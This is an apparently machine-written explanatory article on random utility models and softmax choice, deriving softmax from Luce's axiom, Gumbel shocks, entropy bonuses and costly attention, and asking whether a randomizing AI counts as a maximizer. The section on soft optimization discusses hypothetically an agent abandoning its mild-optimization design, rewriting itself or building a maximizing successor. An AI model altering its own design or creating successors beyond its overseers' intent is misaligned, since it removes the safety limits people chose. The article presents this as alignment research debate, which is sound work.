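# Random utility models and the rationality of softmax choice

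## What does it mean to call a randomizing AI a utility maximizer?

A random utility model describes choice as the maximization of a utility that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. The chooser always takes the option with the highest utility at that moment, but the choices look random to someone who sees only the choices. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the best-known formula for such choice probabilities in 1959, and the economist Daniel McFadden later developed it into a practical statistical tool. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden traced the method to ideas from Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The randomness in that work came largely from differences in taste between people. Even if each traveller had steady preferences about buses and cars, the share taking the bus would still look like a probability.

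A language model uses the softmax formula to turn scores for possible next fragments of text into probabilities, then draws one at random. Many learning systems pick their actions in a similar way. In these cases a single system does all the randomizing, whereas the choice frequencies in a random utility model can come from a population of people who each choose consistently. It is much less obvious that a single randomizing system maximizes anything, or that calling it a maximizer would help anyone judge whether it is safe.

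### Softmax choice and its relatives

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A stochastic choice function gives the probability of choosing each option on each menu. For example, someone might choose tea with probability 0.7 when the menu is tea and coffee, and choose tea, coffee and water with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 when water is added. The definition doesn't require any relation between these two sets of probabilities, so a theory of choice has to supply one.

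Softmax choice, also called logit choice, supplies a strict one. Each option x has a base utility u(x), and the agent chooses x with probability

p(x) = exp(u(x)/τ) / Σ exp(u(y)/τ),

where the sum runs over every option y on the menu. The number τ is the temperature, which sets the scale of the randomness. With two options of utility 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. Cooling the agent to τ = 0.1 raises the better option's probability to 0.99995, and heating it to τ = 10 lowers it to 0.525, close to a coin flip. Only utility differences divided by τ matter, so utilities of 10 and 0 at τ = 10 give 0.731 again.

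Adding a third option with utility 0 to the menu at τ = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, but the odds of choosing the first option over the second remain 2.72 to 1. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) restates Luce's theorem: when every option has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities follow a formula of this kind if and only if the odds between any two options do not depend on what else is on the menu.

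An expected-utility maximizer assigns a value to each possible outcome and a probability to each outcome given each action, then takes the action with the highest average value. Offered a choice between a 60 percent chance of utility 1 (otherwise 0) and a certain utility of 0.5, it gambles every time because 0.6 is greater than 0.5. An agent applying softmax to those two averages at τ = 1 would gamble about 52 percent of the time.

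The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, falls between the two. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and samples from the top fraction q. With 100 equally likely actions and q = 0.1, each of the ten best has probability 0.1 and the other ninety have none. Softmax, by contrast, gives every action some probability. If the 100 utilities ran from 0.01 to 1.00, softmax at τ = 1 would pick the best action only about 2.7 times as often as the worst.

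### Why randomizing looks like a mistake

For a utility function u, a random policy that chooses x with probability p(x) has expected utility Σ p(x)u(x). This is a weighted average of the utilities on the menu, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In the two-option case, softmax has an expected utility of 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0 = 0.731, while an agent that always took the first option would have an expected utility of 1. A random policy therefore does worse than always choosing a best option, unless it chooses only among options tied for best, in which case it does equally well.

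Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, makes the general point that randomizing can help only under a measure of value that ranks some mixture above everything in the mixture. Expected utility never does this, because it is linear in the probabilities. The argument doesn't establish the size of the loss from randomizing, which may be tiny. With two options whose utilities differ by d, softmax loses d/(1 + exp(d/τ)) on average. This never exceeds about 0.28τ, because the agent rarely misses a large difference and loses little by missing a small one. The agent could still avoid the loss by always taking the better option.

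Icard discusses exceptions to this. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors will learn your strategy before moving, your best strategy is to play all three moves with equal probability, because the opponent can exploit any other. The averaging argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that randomizing doesn't change what the opponent does. Another exception is an agent that can't form sensible probabilities before it has to act.

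Icard's more surprising exception is limited memory. Suppose an agent must guess whether a coin lands heads 99 percent or 90 percent of the time, with both equally likely at first, and has only two internal states, one for each guess. The best deterministic agent switches permanently to "90 percent" at the first tails. It is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 flips and hardly better than chance after 500. An agent that instead switches back to "99 percent" with probability about 0.03 each time it sees heads is right at least 77 percent of the time after the first few dozen flips, however long the sequence runs.

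None of this justifies randomizing for the softmax agent with utilities 1 and 0, because it has no opponent, nothing to remember and no doubt about which option is better. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considered several justifications for choosing at random and concluded that it is hard to make sense of the practice without accepting awkward consequences. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, disputes the frequent dismissal of random choice as irrational. But when utility is fixed and one option is clearly better, the averaging argument is about as secure as any in this area.

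### Soft optimization and its critics

Some designers want AI systems that do not maximize, because they worry that the utility function will leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's result, gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a wiki page on the same goal, describes an agent that paints one car pink and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

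Randomizing is one way to limit how hard an AI optimizes, and quantilizers do this with a guarantee. Taylor proved that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, because restricting the distribution to its top tenth multiplies the probability of any single action by at most ten. A disastrous action with base probability 0.01 therefore rises to at most 0.1. How reassuring this is depends on the base distribution. Softmax over utilities alone has no trusted base distribution, so the bound does not apply to it.

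Critics doubt that a capable agent would keep randomizing. The 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that an agent that does not look like an expected-utility maximizer must be following a dominated strategy, one that does strictly worse than some other strategy by the agent's own standards. Softmax with a fixed utility appears to be a clear example of such a strategy. An agent that can work out that it earns 0.731 where it could earn 1 has a motive to stop randomizing, or to build a successor that does not randomize.

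AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that this pressure exists but says it may often be too weak to matter, since an agent must notice the flaw, care about the loss and be able to change itself. Sources also disagree about whether a quantilizer would remain one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, finds "no special reason" for a quantilizer to preserve its algorithm when it improves itself. The LessWrong page is more hopeful, arguing that a quantilizer is not just as happy to become a maximizer. MIRI says this hope depends on handing decisions to a maximizer being bizarre under the base distribution.

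### Utility plus a shock

A defender of softmax can answer the critics by denying that the agent's utility is fixed. Suppose that at the moment of choice each option x receives a random shock ε(x), and the agent takes the option with the largest sum u(x) + ε(x). If two options have utilities 1 and 0 and receive shocks of −0.2 and 1.5, the sums are 0.8 and 1.5, and the agent takes the second option because it is best at that moment. If the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the first option wins 73.1 percent of the time, the same as under softmax at τ = 1. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) presents softmax choice this way, as utility plus independent errors.

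The averaging argument no longer applies, because it assumed that utility was fixed. If the shocks are adjusted to average zero and counted as part of utility, an agent that always takes the first option gets 1 on average, while an agent that takes the option with the larger sum of base utility and shock gets ln(e + 1), or about 1.313. The second agent therefore does better by 0.313 when the shocks count, but its choices fall 0.269 short of the best policy when only base utility counts. These calculations don't settle whether the shocks should count.

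On one view, this reply succeeds. On this view, the randomizing agent is a coherent maximizer because every choice it makes is its best option at the time, and the critics mistook a changing utility for a failure to maximize. A softly optimizing AI would then have no flaw to repair.

The opposing view is that the reply shows nothing, because some account of this kind fits any behaviour. AI Impacts, crediting the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, makes the same point about agents that do not randomize. For any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above all others. Random choice from a single menu is just as easy to fit. If an agent picks the first of two options 90 percent of the time, softmax with τ = 1 matches that exactly when the utility difference is ln 9, about 2.2. If the figure were 60 percent, a difference of about 0.41 would match. Since softmax can fit either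 figure, the fit gives no reason to think the agent is sensible, let alone safe.

Economists have had a similar dispute about people. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) observe that many theorists treat anyone who fits a random utility model as rational. They call this position "suspect" and give the example of a politician who, every time an issue comes up, speaks as an unflinching republican or as an astute socialist with probability one half each. The politician always maximizes their utility at that moment, yet most people would call this behavior inconsistent.

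One way to compare random choosers is to keep every option whose probability is at least some fraction λ of the most likely option's, then ask whether the options kept on each menu could come from maximizing a single preference, possibly an incomplete one. Some random utility models do as badly as possible by this standard. Softmax passes at every λ because an option is kept exactly when its utility is within τ ln(1/λ) of the best on the menu, where τ is the softmax temperature, and this threshold is the same for every menu.

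This result favors softmax, but the shocks don't explain it, since the politician has a random utility too. The support is also modest, because choosing uniformly at random from every menu gets a perfect score as well. An agent indifferent between all options might choose that way. The test measures consistency between menus and leaves out how much utility the agent gives up, which was the concern in the averaging argument.

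### Existence, mechanism and prediction

People disagree partly because they conflate three questions: whether a utility representation exists, whether it describes the mechanism inside the system, and whether it predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed.

Whether a single distribution over utility functions can reproduce an agent's choice probabilities on every menu is a mathematical question. This condition is restrictive mainly because the distribution must be the same for all menus. If it could vary, an analyst could pick new utilities for each menu and fit any choice probabilities.

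A random utility model can fit an AI's choices without describing how the AI makes them. One program can compute a choice probability of 0.731 and compare it with a random number between 0 and 1. Another can draw two Gumbel shocks, add one to each option's base utility, and choose the option with the larger sum. Their choices have identical statistics, but only the second program contains anything like a shock. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* draws the same distinction in a case without randomness. A hospital administrator who funds everything costing under $500,000 per life saved and refuses everything over $600,000 acts as if a life had a price. Any price between those figures is consistent with these decisions, though the administrator may never have thought of one.

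Using the model for safety means predicting choices on new menus, which requires more than a good fit to past choices. Suppose engineers test an agent on small menus and find that softmax at τ = 1 fits well. The agent would choose a harmful action five units of utility below the best one in about 0.7 percent of choices between the two. If the menu instead had a thousand such harmful actions and the single good one, the same formula implies a harmful choice 87 percent of the time. The second figure is credible only if the agent keeps the same utilities and temperature on the larger, untested menu.

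## How does softmax choice follow from utility plus random shocks, and what else produces it?

Luce reached the softmax formula in 1959 without using shocks at all. He began with a restriction on how choice probabilities on different menus fit together. Write p(x, A) for the probability of choosing option x from menu A, and p(B, A) for the probability that the choice from A lands somewhere in a smaller set of options B. Luce's choice axiom requires that

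p(x, A) = p(x, B) × p(B, A)

whenever x is in B and B is part of A. The probabilities are then the same as if the agent first narrowed the menu to B and then chose from B as though it had never contained anything else. In the earlier example of tea, coffee and water, someone picked tea over coffee with probability 0.7, and picked water with probability 0.3 once it was available. The axiom would require this person to pick tea from the larger menu with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The figure in the example was 0.5, so this person breaks the axiom, though only just.

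### From Luce's axiom to a formula

Suppose every option has some chance on every menu, and apply the axiom to two options by setting B = {x, y}. Then p(x, A) = p(x, {x, y}) × p({x, y}, A), and the same equation holds with y in place of x on the left and in the first factor. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the common factor:

p(x, A) / p(y, A) = p(x, {x, y}) / p(y, {x, y}).

The odds on the large menu equal the odds on the pair, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Now pick any option r as a benchmark, and let v(x) be the odds of x against r. On a menu containing x, y and r, the odds of x against y are v(x)/v(y), and by the previous step they must be v(x)/v(y) on every other menu too. Probabilities on a menu sum to one, so

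p(x, A) = v(x) / Σ v(y),

where the sum runs over the menu. Setting u(x) = τ ln v(x) turns this into softmax. A different benchmark would multiply every v by the same constant, which cancels. The formula also makes odds multiply along a chain. If an agent prefers x to y at 2 to 1 and y to z at 3 to 1, it must prefer x to z at 6 to 1.

The step from v to u only relabels the weights. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, points out that many other functions could replace the exponential, because u was defined after the fact to make the formula work. The choice of function matters when the utility scale is set independently of the choices, as it is when the options are sums of money. An agent that chooses in proportion to the money and one that applies softmax to it at τ = 1 both satisfy Luce's axiom, but the first favors $2 over $1 by odds of 2 to 1 and the second by 2.72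 to 1. If both sums increase by $1,000, the first agent becomes almost indifferent, while the second agent's odds stay the same.

So the axiom guarantees that an agent is a softmax chooser for some utility, but not for a reward an engineer wrote down in advance. To make that link, McFadden assumed that the log odds between two options equal the difference in their utilities. Breitmoser objects that this amounts to assuming softmax for pairs, which Luce's axiom then extends to larger menus.

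### Thurstone's shocks and the road to McFadden

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each stimulus, such as a tone whose loudness a subject has to judge, produces a fluctuating inner value, and that the subject picks the tone with the larger value at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, writes this value as a fixed number plus a random disturbance, which makes Thurstone's proposal the independent-shock model. Thurstone gave the disturbances a normal distribution but suggested that researchers might try other shapes. He was unlikely to think of the Gumbel distribution, which became prominent in statistics only from 1928, when Fisher and Tippett studied the largest value in a long series of random draws.

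A table in Luce's 1959 book showed that, for pairs, the choice axiom and Thurstone's model make almost the same predictions. Adams and Messick had already shown in 1957 that the predictions would be identical if the difference between two shocks were logistic, meaning that it falls below d with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Luce asked which shocks have logistic differences, and whether any of them would also reproduce the axiom's predictions on larger menus. Holman and Marley found that Gumbel shocks do both. Luce and Suppes published this result in a 1965 handbook chapter.

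Jacob Marschak brought these ideas to economists. In 1960 he and H. D. Block proved that some random utility model lies behind every set of probabilities of Luce's form, though their proof did not construct one. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, credits Marley with a simpler proof that did. McFadden then made base utility a weighted sum of things an economist can measure, such as fares and travel times, so that the weights could be estimated from the choices people make. (He called the Gumbel distribution "Weibull", and other authors call it the double exponential or the type I extreme value distribution.)

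McFadden also explained why Thurstone's idea appeals to economists. One subject who draws a new utility function before every choice produces the same probabilities as a population of people with fixed but differing utilities, and that population fits the ordinary theory of the rational consumer. A single AI system that randomizes is not such a population, so economists' acceptance of the model is little evidence that the system is rational.

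### Why Gumbel shocks give softmax

A Gumbel shock with scale τ falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t/τ)). Differentiating gives its density,

f(t) = (1/τ) exp(−t/τ) exp(−exp(−t/τ)).

Option x wins if every other option y has a shock smaller than ε(x) + u(x) − u(y). Suppose that ε(x) happens to equal t. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that x beats all the others is the product, over every y other than x, of

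exp(−exp(−(t + u(x) − u(y))/τ)).

To get the overall probability that x wins, multiply this product by the density f(t) and integrate over t. The density already contains the factor exp(−exp(−t/τ)), which is exactly what the expression above gives when y is x itself. The product can therefore run over the whole menu, and its exponents add up:

p(x) = ∫ (1/τ) exp(−t/τ) exp(−S exp(−t/τ)) dt, with S = Σ exp((u(y) − u(x))/τ).

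Now substitute s = exp(−t/τ). As t runs from minus infinity to infinity, s falls from infinity to zero, and the integral becomes

p(x) = ∫ exp(−S s) ds = 1/S, with s running from 0 to infinity.

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(u(x)/τ) gives the softmax formula. Mukoyama (2019), in *Discrete Choice with Random Utility*, computes the same integral for Gumbel shocks shifted to have mean zero. The shift changes every option's utility by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which option is chosen.

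Take three options with base utilities 2, 1 and 0, at τ = 1. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. On one occasion the shocks might be 0.2, 1.6 and −0.4. The totals would be 2.2, 2.6 and −0.4, so the agent would choose the middle option. Over many occasions, the agent chooses the middle option about a quarter of the time.

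Holman and Marley's proof, as Yellott presents it, converts the totals of base utility and shock into waiting times. Each option has an imaginary alarm clock that rings at a random time, with an average of exp(u(x)/τ) rings per hour, and the option whose clock rings first is chosen. In the example, the three clocks have rates of 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and each clock's chance of ringing first equals its share of the total rate. Multiplying the logarithm of each ringing time by minus τ gives the option's base utility plus a Gumbel shock, so the earliest ring becomes the largest total. The substitution in the integral above reverses this step.

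### The expected value of the best option

The largest total on the menu falls below m only if every total does. Multiplying the separate probabilities shows that the largest total is itself a Gumbel variable, shifted up by τ ln Σ exp(u(y)/τ). Its average is therefore

τ ln Σ exp(u(y)/τ) + 0.577τ.

The constant 0.577 is Euler's constant, the mean of a Gumbel shock at τ = 1, and it disappears if the shocks are shifted to average zero. The first term is often called the log-sum. In the example it is ln 11.107 = 2.408, while the agent's average base utility is 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 = 1.575. The difference, 0.833, is the chosen option's average shock when shocks are shifted to average zero, and it is positive because an option with a high shock is more likely to be chosen.

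As τ falls towards zero, the log-sum approaches the highest base utility on the menu, and the agent picks the best option, or splits its choices evenly if several are tied. Mukoyama notes that the log-sum gives economists a smooth substitute for the maximum, which has kinks.

With Gumbel shocks, the size of the winning total is also independent of which option wins. Breitmoser takes this unusual property from a 1981 paper by Robertson and Strauss. In the example, with shocks that average zero, the winning total averages 2.408 whichever option wins. The winning option's shock averages 2.408 when the worst option wins, but only 0.408 when the best one does. If the shocks are part of what the agent wants, its rare choices of the worst option are on average as good for it as its usual choices. If the shocks are mistakes, the agent chooses the worst option only when a large mistake favours that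 option.

### What choices reveal about the shocks

Gumbel shocks produce softmax, but whether other shocks do too depends on the size of the menus. With two options, only the difference between the shocks matters, and many shock distributions can produce the same distribution of differences. The simplest example is the reversed Gumbel, a mirror image with its longer tail on the left. Reversing the sign of both shocks reverses the sign of their difference, but this difference has a logistic distribution, which is symmetric, so the choice probabilities for pairs don't change. Yellott also cites an example that Laha constructed in 1964, but its formula fills a page, and Yellott doubts that anyone would want to base a theory of choice on it.

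Three options are enough to remove the ambiguity. Yellott proved that if the shocks are independent, identically distributed and unaffected by the menu, the model satisfies Luce's axiom on every pair and triple if and only if the shocks are Gumbel. The axiom must hold for all possible base utilities, and the difference between two shocks must have a continuous distribution that covers the whole number line. McFadden had published a similar result in 1974 with an extra technical condition, which *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, calls "translation completeness".

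Yellott's proof uses the characteristic function φ(t), the average value of exp(itε), which uniquely determines a distribution. Choices between pairs determine only the product φ(t)φ(−t). This fixes the size of the complex number φ(t) but not its angle, so different shock distributions can give the same product. Choices from triples determine the joint distribution of two differences that share a shock, and therefore the product φ(s)φ(t)φ(−s−t). Suppose two shock distributions, put on the same scale, fit the same triples, and let h be the ratio of their characteristic functions. Then h(s)h(t) = h(s + t) for all s and t. The only acceptable solutions are h(t) = exp(ibt) for some number b, so one distribution is the other shifted by b. The argument can divide by φ because the Gumbel's characteristic function is never zero.

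These results concern the shape of the shocks' distribution, and they assume rather than show that a softmax chooser has shocks at all. They also assume that the shocks are independent. Adding the same random amount to every option's total can make the shocks dependent without changing any choice, so no number of observed choices could rule it out.

A second theorem of Yellott's helps explain why the Gumbel is special. If an agent choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered k identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of ending up with coffee should stay the same. Yellott showed that among independent-shock models only the Gumbel guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel shocks has the same distribution as a single Gumbel shock plus τ ln k, so every drink gains the same amount and the choice probabilities don't change. The largest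 of k normal shocks becomes less variable as k grows, so the agent chooses its favourite drink more often. If the shocks had an upper limit, the largest shock for each drink would approach that limit as k grows, and the agent would almost always choose its favourite.

### Normal and reversed Gumbel shocks

In the example with utilities 2, 1 and 0, replacing the shocks with reversed Gumbel shocks changes the choice probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.702, 0.245 and 0.053. When only the best and middle options are available, the best is still chosen 73.1 percent of the time. Adding the worst option raises the odds of choosing the best over the middle one from 2.72 to 2.87, so independence of irrelevant alternatives fails even though the shocks are independent.

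The gap grows with the number of options. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, imagine shoppers choosing between five pairs of running shoes with base utilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2. With Gumbel shocks, the least attractive pair gets 7.6 percent of sales and the most attractive gets 43.7 percent. With reversed Gumbel shocks, the shares are 3.2 and 52.7 percent. Normal shocks with the same variance fall in between, at about 6 and 45 percent. Weak options do better under Gumbel shocks because the distribution's long right tail occasionally gives them a large boost. Under reversed Gumbel shocks, large boosts are rare, so a weak option is usually chosen only when all of its rivals draw unfavorable shocks at once.

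Carson and colleagues compared shock distributions on six standard datasets of human choices. Reversed Gumbel shocks fit better than Gumbel shocks in all six and better than normal shocks in five. So the Gumbel's convenience is not a good reason to expect Gumbel shocks in a system that nobody designed to use softmax.

The shape of the shocks can affect safety more than tests on pairs of actions would reveal. The earlier agent's harmful actions each lie five units of utility below its one good action. Under softmax, it chooses a harmful action 0.7 percent of the time when the menu has one such action, and 87 percent when it has a thousand. Reversed Gumbel shocks give exactly the same 0.7 percent for the pair, but only about 5 percent for the large menu. Normal shocks with the same variance give about 0.3 percent and 27 percent. Tests on pairs alone, however many there were, could not distinguish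 softmax from choice with reversed Gumbel shocks.

Normal shocks are an exception to this ambiguity. A theorem Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent shocks is normal, each shock must be normal. Choices between pairs can therefore identify normal shocks in principle, but the normal and logistic curves are so close that it would take a great many choices to tell them apart.

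The asymmetry of the Gumbel also creates a puzzle about picking the worst option, which Luce noticed in 1959. Suppose the agent does this by taking the option with the smallest total of base utility and shock. This is the same as flipping every sign and taking the largest total, so the shocks are now reversed Gumbel and the choices no longer follow softmax. In the example, the agent would pick the worst option 70.2 percent of the time, whereas softmax applied to the negated utilities would pick it 66.5 percent of the time. Yellott points out that softmax returns if the agent flips the sign of only the base utilities. That makes more sense if the shocks are errors in carrying out the choice, which don't change sign with the instructions, than if they are part of what the agent wants.

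### Softmax from a bonus for randomness

Softmax can also come from an agent whose utility never changes but which values being unpredictable. Let H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) be the entropy of a random policy. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n options are equally likely. Now let the agent choose its probabilities to maximize

Σ p(x)u(x) + τH(p).

Write s(x) for the softmax probabilities. By the softmax formula, u(x) = τ ln s(x) + τ ln Σ exp(u(y)/τ), and substituting this into the objective gives

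τ ln Σ exp(u(y)/τ) − τ Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/s(x)).

The first term is the log-sum again, and the agent can't change it. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals s, so softmax is the unique best policy. In the example with utilities 2, 1 and 0, always taking the best option scores 2 and choosing uniformly scores 1 + ln 3 = 2.099. Softmax scores 1.575 + 0.833 = 2.408.

The entropy bonus is worth 0.833, the same as the average shock of the chosen option in the Gumbel model. The two agents choose with the same frequencies and reach the same total score. The Gumbel agent gains the extra 0.833 by taking options when they are unusually attractive, while the entropy agent gets it as a reward for randomizing. The averaging argument against random policies fails here because a mixture can have higher entropy than everything in it, though not higher expected utility.

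Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2024), in *Decomposable Stochastic Choice*, trace the mathematics to statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's possible states at a fixed average energy. A gas can fit this formula without having goals. When an AI is trained with an explicit entropy bonus, its designers at least chose the objective, whereas for other softmax systems the objective is just one more description that fits.

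### Softmax from costly attention

A third derivation starts from ignorance. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay studied an agent that doesn't know how good its options are but can pay to find out. The cost is proportional to the amount of uncertainty that the information removes, measured by entropy. The agent decides what to learn and when to stop, and then takes the option that looks best. As Breitmoser summarizes their result, the choice probabilities take the form

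p(x) = q(x) exp(u(x)/τ) / Σ q(y) exp(u(y)/τ),

where u is the true utility, τ is the price of a unit of information, and the weights q reflect what the agent believed before it looked into anything. If those beliefs treated all the options alike, the weights cancel and plain softmax remains. If the weights on the options with utilities 2, 1 and 0 were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the probabilities would be 0.498, 0.367 and 0.135. An agent that knows two options are near-copies can also allow for this in its weights, so its odds need not be independent of the rest of the menu.

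*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* observes that in the limit as the cost of information goes to zero, the agent always chooses a truly best option, and its prior beliefs only help it break ties.

This is probably the most favourable account of softmax for anyone who wants to call the chooser rational, because the randomness is a sensible response to the cost of information. But the account concerns what happens before the choice, and a program that has already calculated an exact score for every option saves no effort by sometimes picking a lower-scoring one at random. The account would fit better if the scores were rough estimates that the system could improve with more computation. The result also depends on the cost of information having one particular form, and Breitmoser complains that nothing about the agent's behaviour has been used to justify that form.

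### Softmax from keeping unrelated decisions apart

The most recent of these derivations needs neither shocks nor Luce's axiom. Suppose a shopper chooses a soap and a milk, and the value of a pair is the value of the soap plus the value of the milk. An analyst could treat this as two separate decisions or as one decision among pairs. A choice rule satisfies decomposability if both treatments give the same probabilities, with the two choices independent. If the shopper chooses the better soap with probability 2/3 and the better milk with probability 2/3, the rule must assign probability 4/9 to choosing both.

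Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) proved in *Independence of Irrelevant Decisions in Stochastic Choice* that softmax is the only rule with this property, given two mild conditions. Options with higher payoffs must be at least as likely to be chosen as those with lower ones, and small changes in payoffs must change the probabilities only slightly.

A small example shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose an agent choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0 picks the 1 with odds of 2 to 1, and we want to know its odds of picking 3 over 0. We can combine this second choice with three separate copies of the first. Taking the 3 and then three 0s gives a total of 3, and so does taking the 0 and then three 1s. Because the two bundles have equal payoffs, they must be equally likely. Decomposability lets us multiply the probabilities within each bundle, so the odds of 3 over 0 must be 2 × 2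 × 2 = 8 to 1. Each extra unit of payoff doubles the odds, which is softmax with 1/τ = ln 2. This fills the gap Breitmoser found in Luce's axiom, because the payoffs are fixed in advance and the exponential is derived.

Normal shocks fail the test because the agent's behavior would depend on how its decisions were bundled. In an example from Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, an agent with normal shocks takes a payoff of 1 over 0 with probability 0.76, so it should take the better option in both of two such decisions with probability 0.58. If the agent instead treats the two decisions as one menu of four pairs, with a separate shock for each pair, that probability is 0.617.

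Decomposability is a demanding condition, because shoppers who take care over soap may also take care over milk, which makes their choices correlated. Sandomirskiy and colleagues also study a weaker condition, which requires only that the chances of choosing each soap stay the same whether or not the milk is included. Together with the same two mild conditions, this leads to a mixture of softmax rules in which the temperature is random but has the same distribution for every menu. The mixture still limits the choice probabilities. For example, if the payoffs are 0, 2 and 7 and the agent picks the 0 in 5 percent of cases, it must pick the 7 in at least 83.8 percent.

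These theorems do not assume that the agent maximizes, but they do assume that it is more likely to choose options with higher payoffs. The 2024 version requires only that options with equal payoffs have equal probabilities, and its formula allows a negative coefficient on payoffs, so an agent that tends to choose the lowest payoff can keep its unrelated decisions separate just as well as one that tends to choose the highest.

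### Two ways to sample, and where they differ

The two programs in the previous section produce the same choice probabilities. One adds Gumbel shocks to the options' scores, which programmers call the Gumbel-max trick, and the other draws from the softmax probabilities directly. The first program can generate each shock from a random number U between 0 and 1, because −τ ln(−ln U) is a Gumbel shock with scale τ. The second needs only one random number per choice. For options with utilities 2, 1 and 0, it assigns the best option the interval from 0 to 0.665, the middle option the interval from 0.665 to 0.910, and the worst option the rest, then chooses the option whose interval contains the number. Either program could turn a language model's scores into text.

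The programs differ in what they would have chosen on the same draw if an option had been missing. In the program that adds shocks, removing a losing option doesn't change the other totals, so the choice stays the same. If the winning option is removed, the program chooses the one with the second-largest total.

The interval program can change its choice when a losing option is removed. Suppose it draws 0.70 and selects the middle option. Without the worst option, the best option's interval would have run from 0 to 0.731, so the same draw would have selected the best option. This happens for all draws between 0.665 and 0.731, which make up 27 percent of the draws that select the middle option. If the best option wins and is then removed, the interval program always switches to the middle option, while the shock-adding program switches to the worst one 27 percent of the time. Listing the options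 in a different order would change these switches in the interval program but not its choice probabilities.

An engineer can't detect this difference from ordinary records of behaviour, because each random draw is used for only one menu. They would have to read the code, or rerun the program with the same random numbers and one option removed. The difference matters for the claim that a softmax agent always takes what is best for it at the time. On a given draw, the choices the shock-adding program would make from every menu fit a single ranking of the options. With a draw of 0.70, the interval program chooses the middle option from all three, but the best option when only the middle and best are available. No single ranking can produce both choices.

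## Can every random policy be written as maximizing something?

Almost every random policy can be written as maximizing something if the analyst may choose the utilities after seeing the behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses each option x on a menu with probability p(x) > 0, and set u(x) = τ ln p(x). Then exp(u(x)/τ) equals p(x), and since the probabilities sum to one, the softmax formula returns them unchanged. An agent that picks three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is a softmax chooser at τ = 1 with utilities of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. The fit is still perfect if the agent was trying to pick the worst option by some standard, but the utilities then rank the options in the reverse order of that standard.

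Softmax can exactly represent any random policy that gives every option a positive probability. An option that the agent never chooses would need a utility of minus infinity, but a low enough finite utility brings its probability as close to zero as needed.

### Other shocks and changing menus

The same trick works for shocks that are not Gumbel. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, estimated models of people who plan ahead by inferring how much they value each option from how often they choose it. They proved that when the shocks have a positive, continuous density, different sets of utility differences always give different choice probabilities. This left open whether every set of probabilities comes from some set of utilities. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*,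 proved that every set of strictly positive probabilities does if the shocks have a joint density, whether or not they are independent. Hofbauer and Sandholm had proved this in 2002 under stronger assumptions.

With two options, this holds because the first option's probability moves continuously from 0 to 1 as its utility rises from far below the second's to far above it, passing through every value in between. With more options, Norets and Takahashi need a theorem from topology to show that no combination of positive probabilities is skipped.

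The agent from earlier picks the first of two options 90 percent of the time, which under softmax at τ = 1 means that option's utility is higher by about 2.2. With standard normal shocks the difference would be 1.81, and with shocks uniform between 0 and 1 it would be 0.55. All three figures fit the agent's choices equally well. As Norets and Takahashi note, choice probabilities cannot narrow down the distribution of the shocks unless something else restricts the utilities. Yellott could identify Gumbel shocks from triples only because his theorem assumes that the base utilities stay the same from menu to menu.

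If utility may change with the menu, the last restriction disappears. The tea drinker from earlier, who breaks Luce's axiom when water joins the menu, becomes a softmax chooser with u(x, A) = τ ln p(x, A). So does someone who picks tea over coffee 10 percent of the time but picks tea 90 percent of the time once water is available. If the whole distribution of utilities may depend on the menu, every stochastic choice function can be written as maximization, even one with zero probabilities. The analyst can suppose that the agent draws option x with probability p(x, A), gives it utility 1 and everything else utility 0, and then maximizes.

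The three pairs and the full menu of tea, coffee and water give five independent choice probabilities. Softmax with fixed utilities has only two adjustable numbers to match them, the utility differences divided by τ, while menu-dependent utilities provide five. A random utility model with one distribution for all menus has less freedom than menu-dependent utilities, and some behaviour contradicts it.

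### Policies that unfold over time

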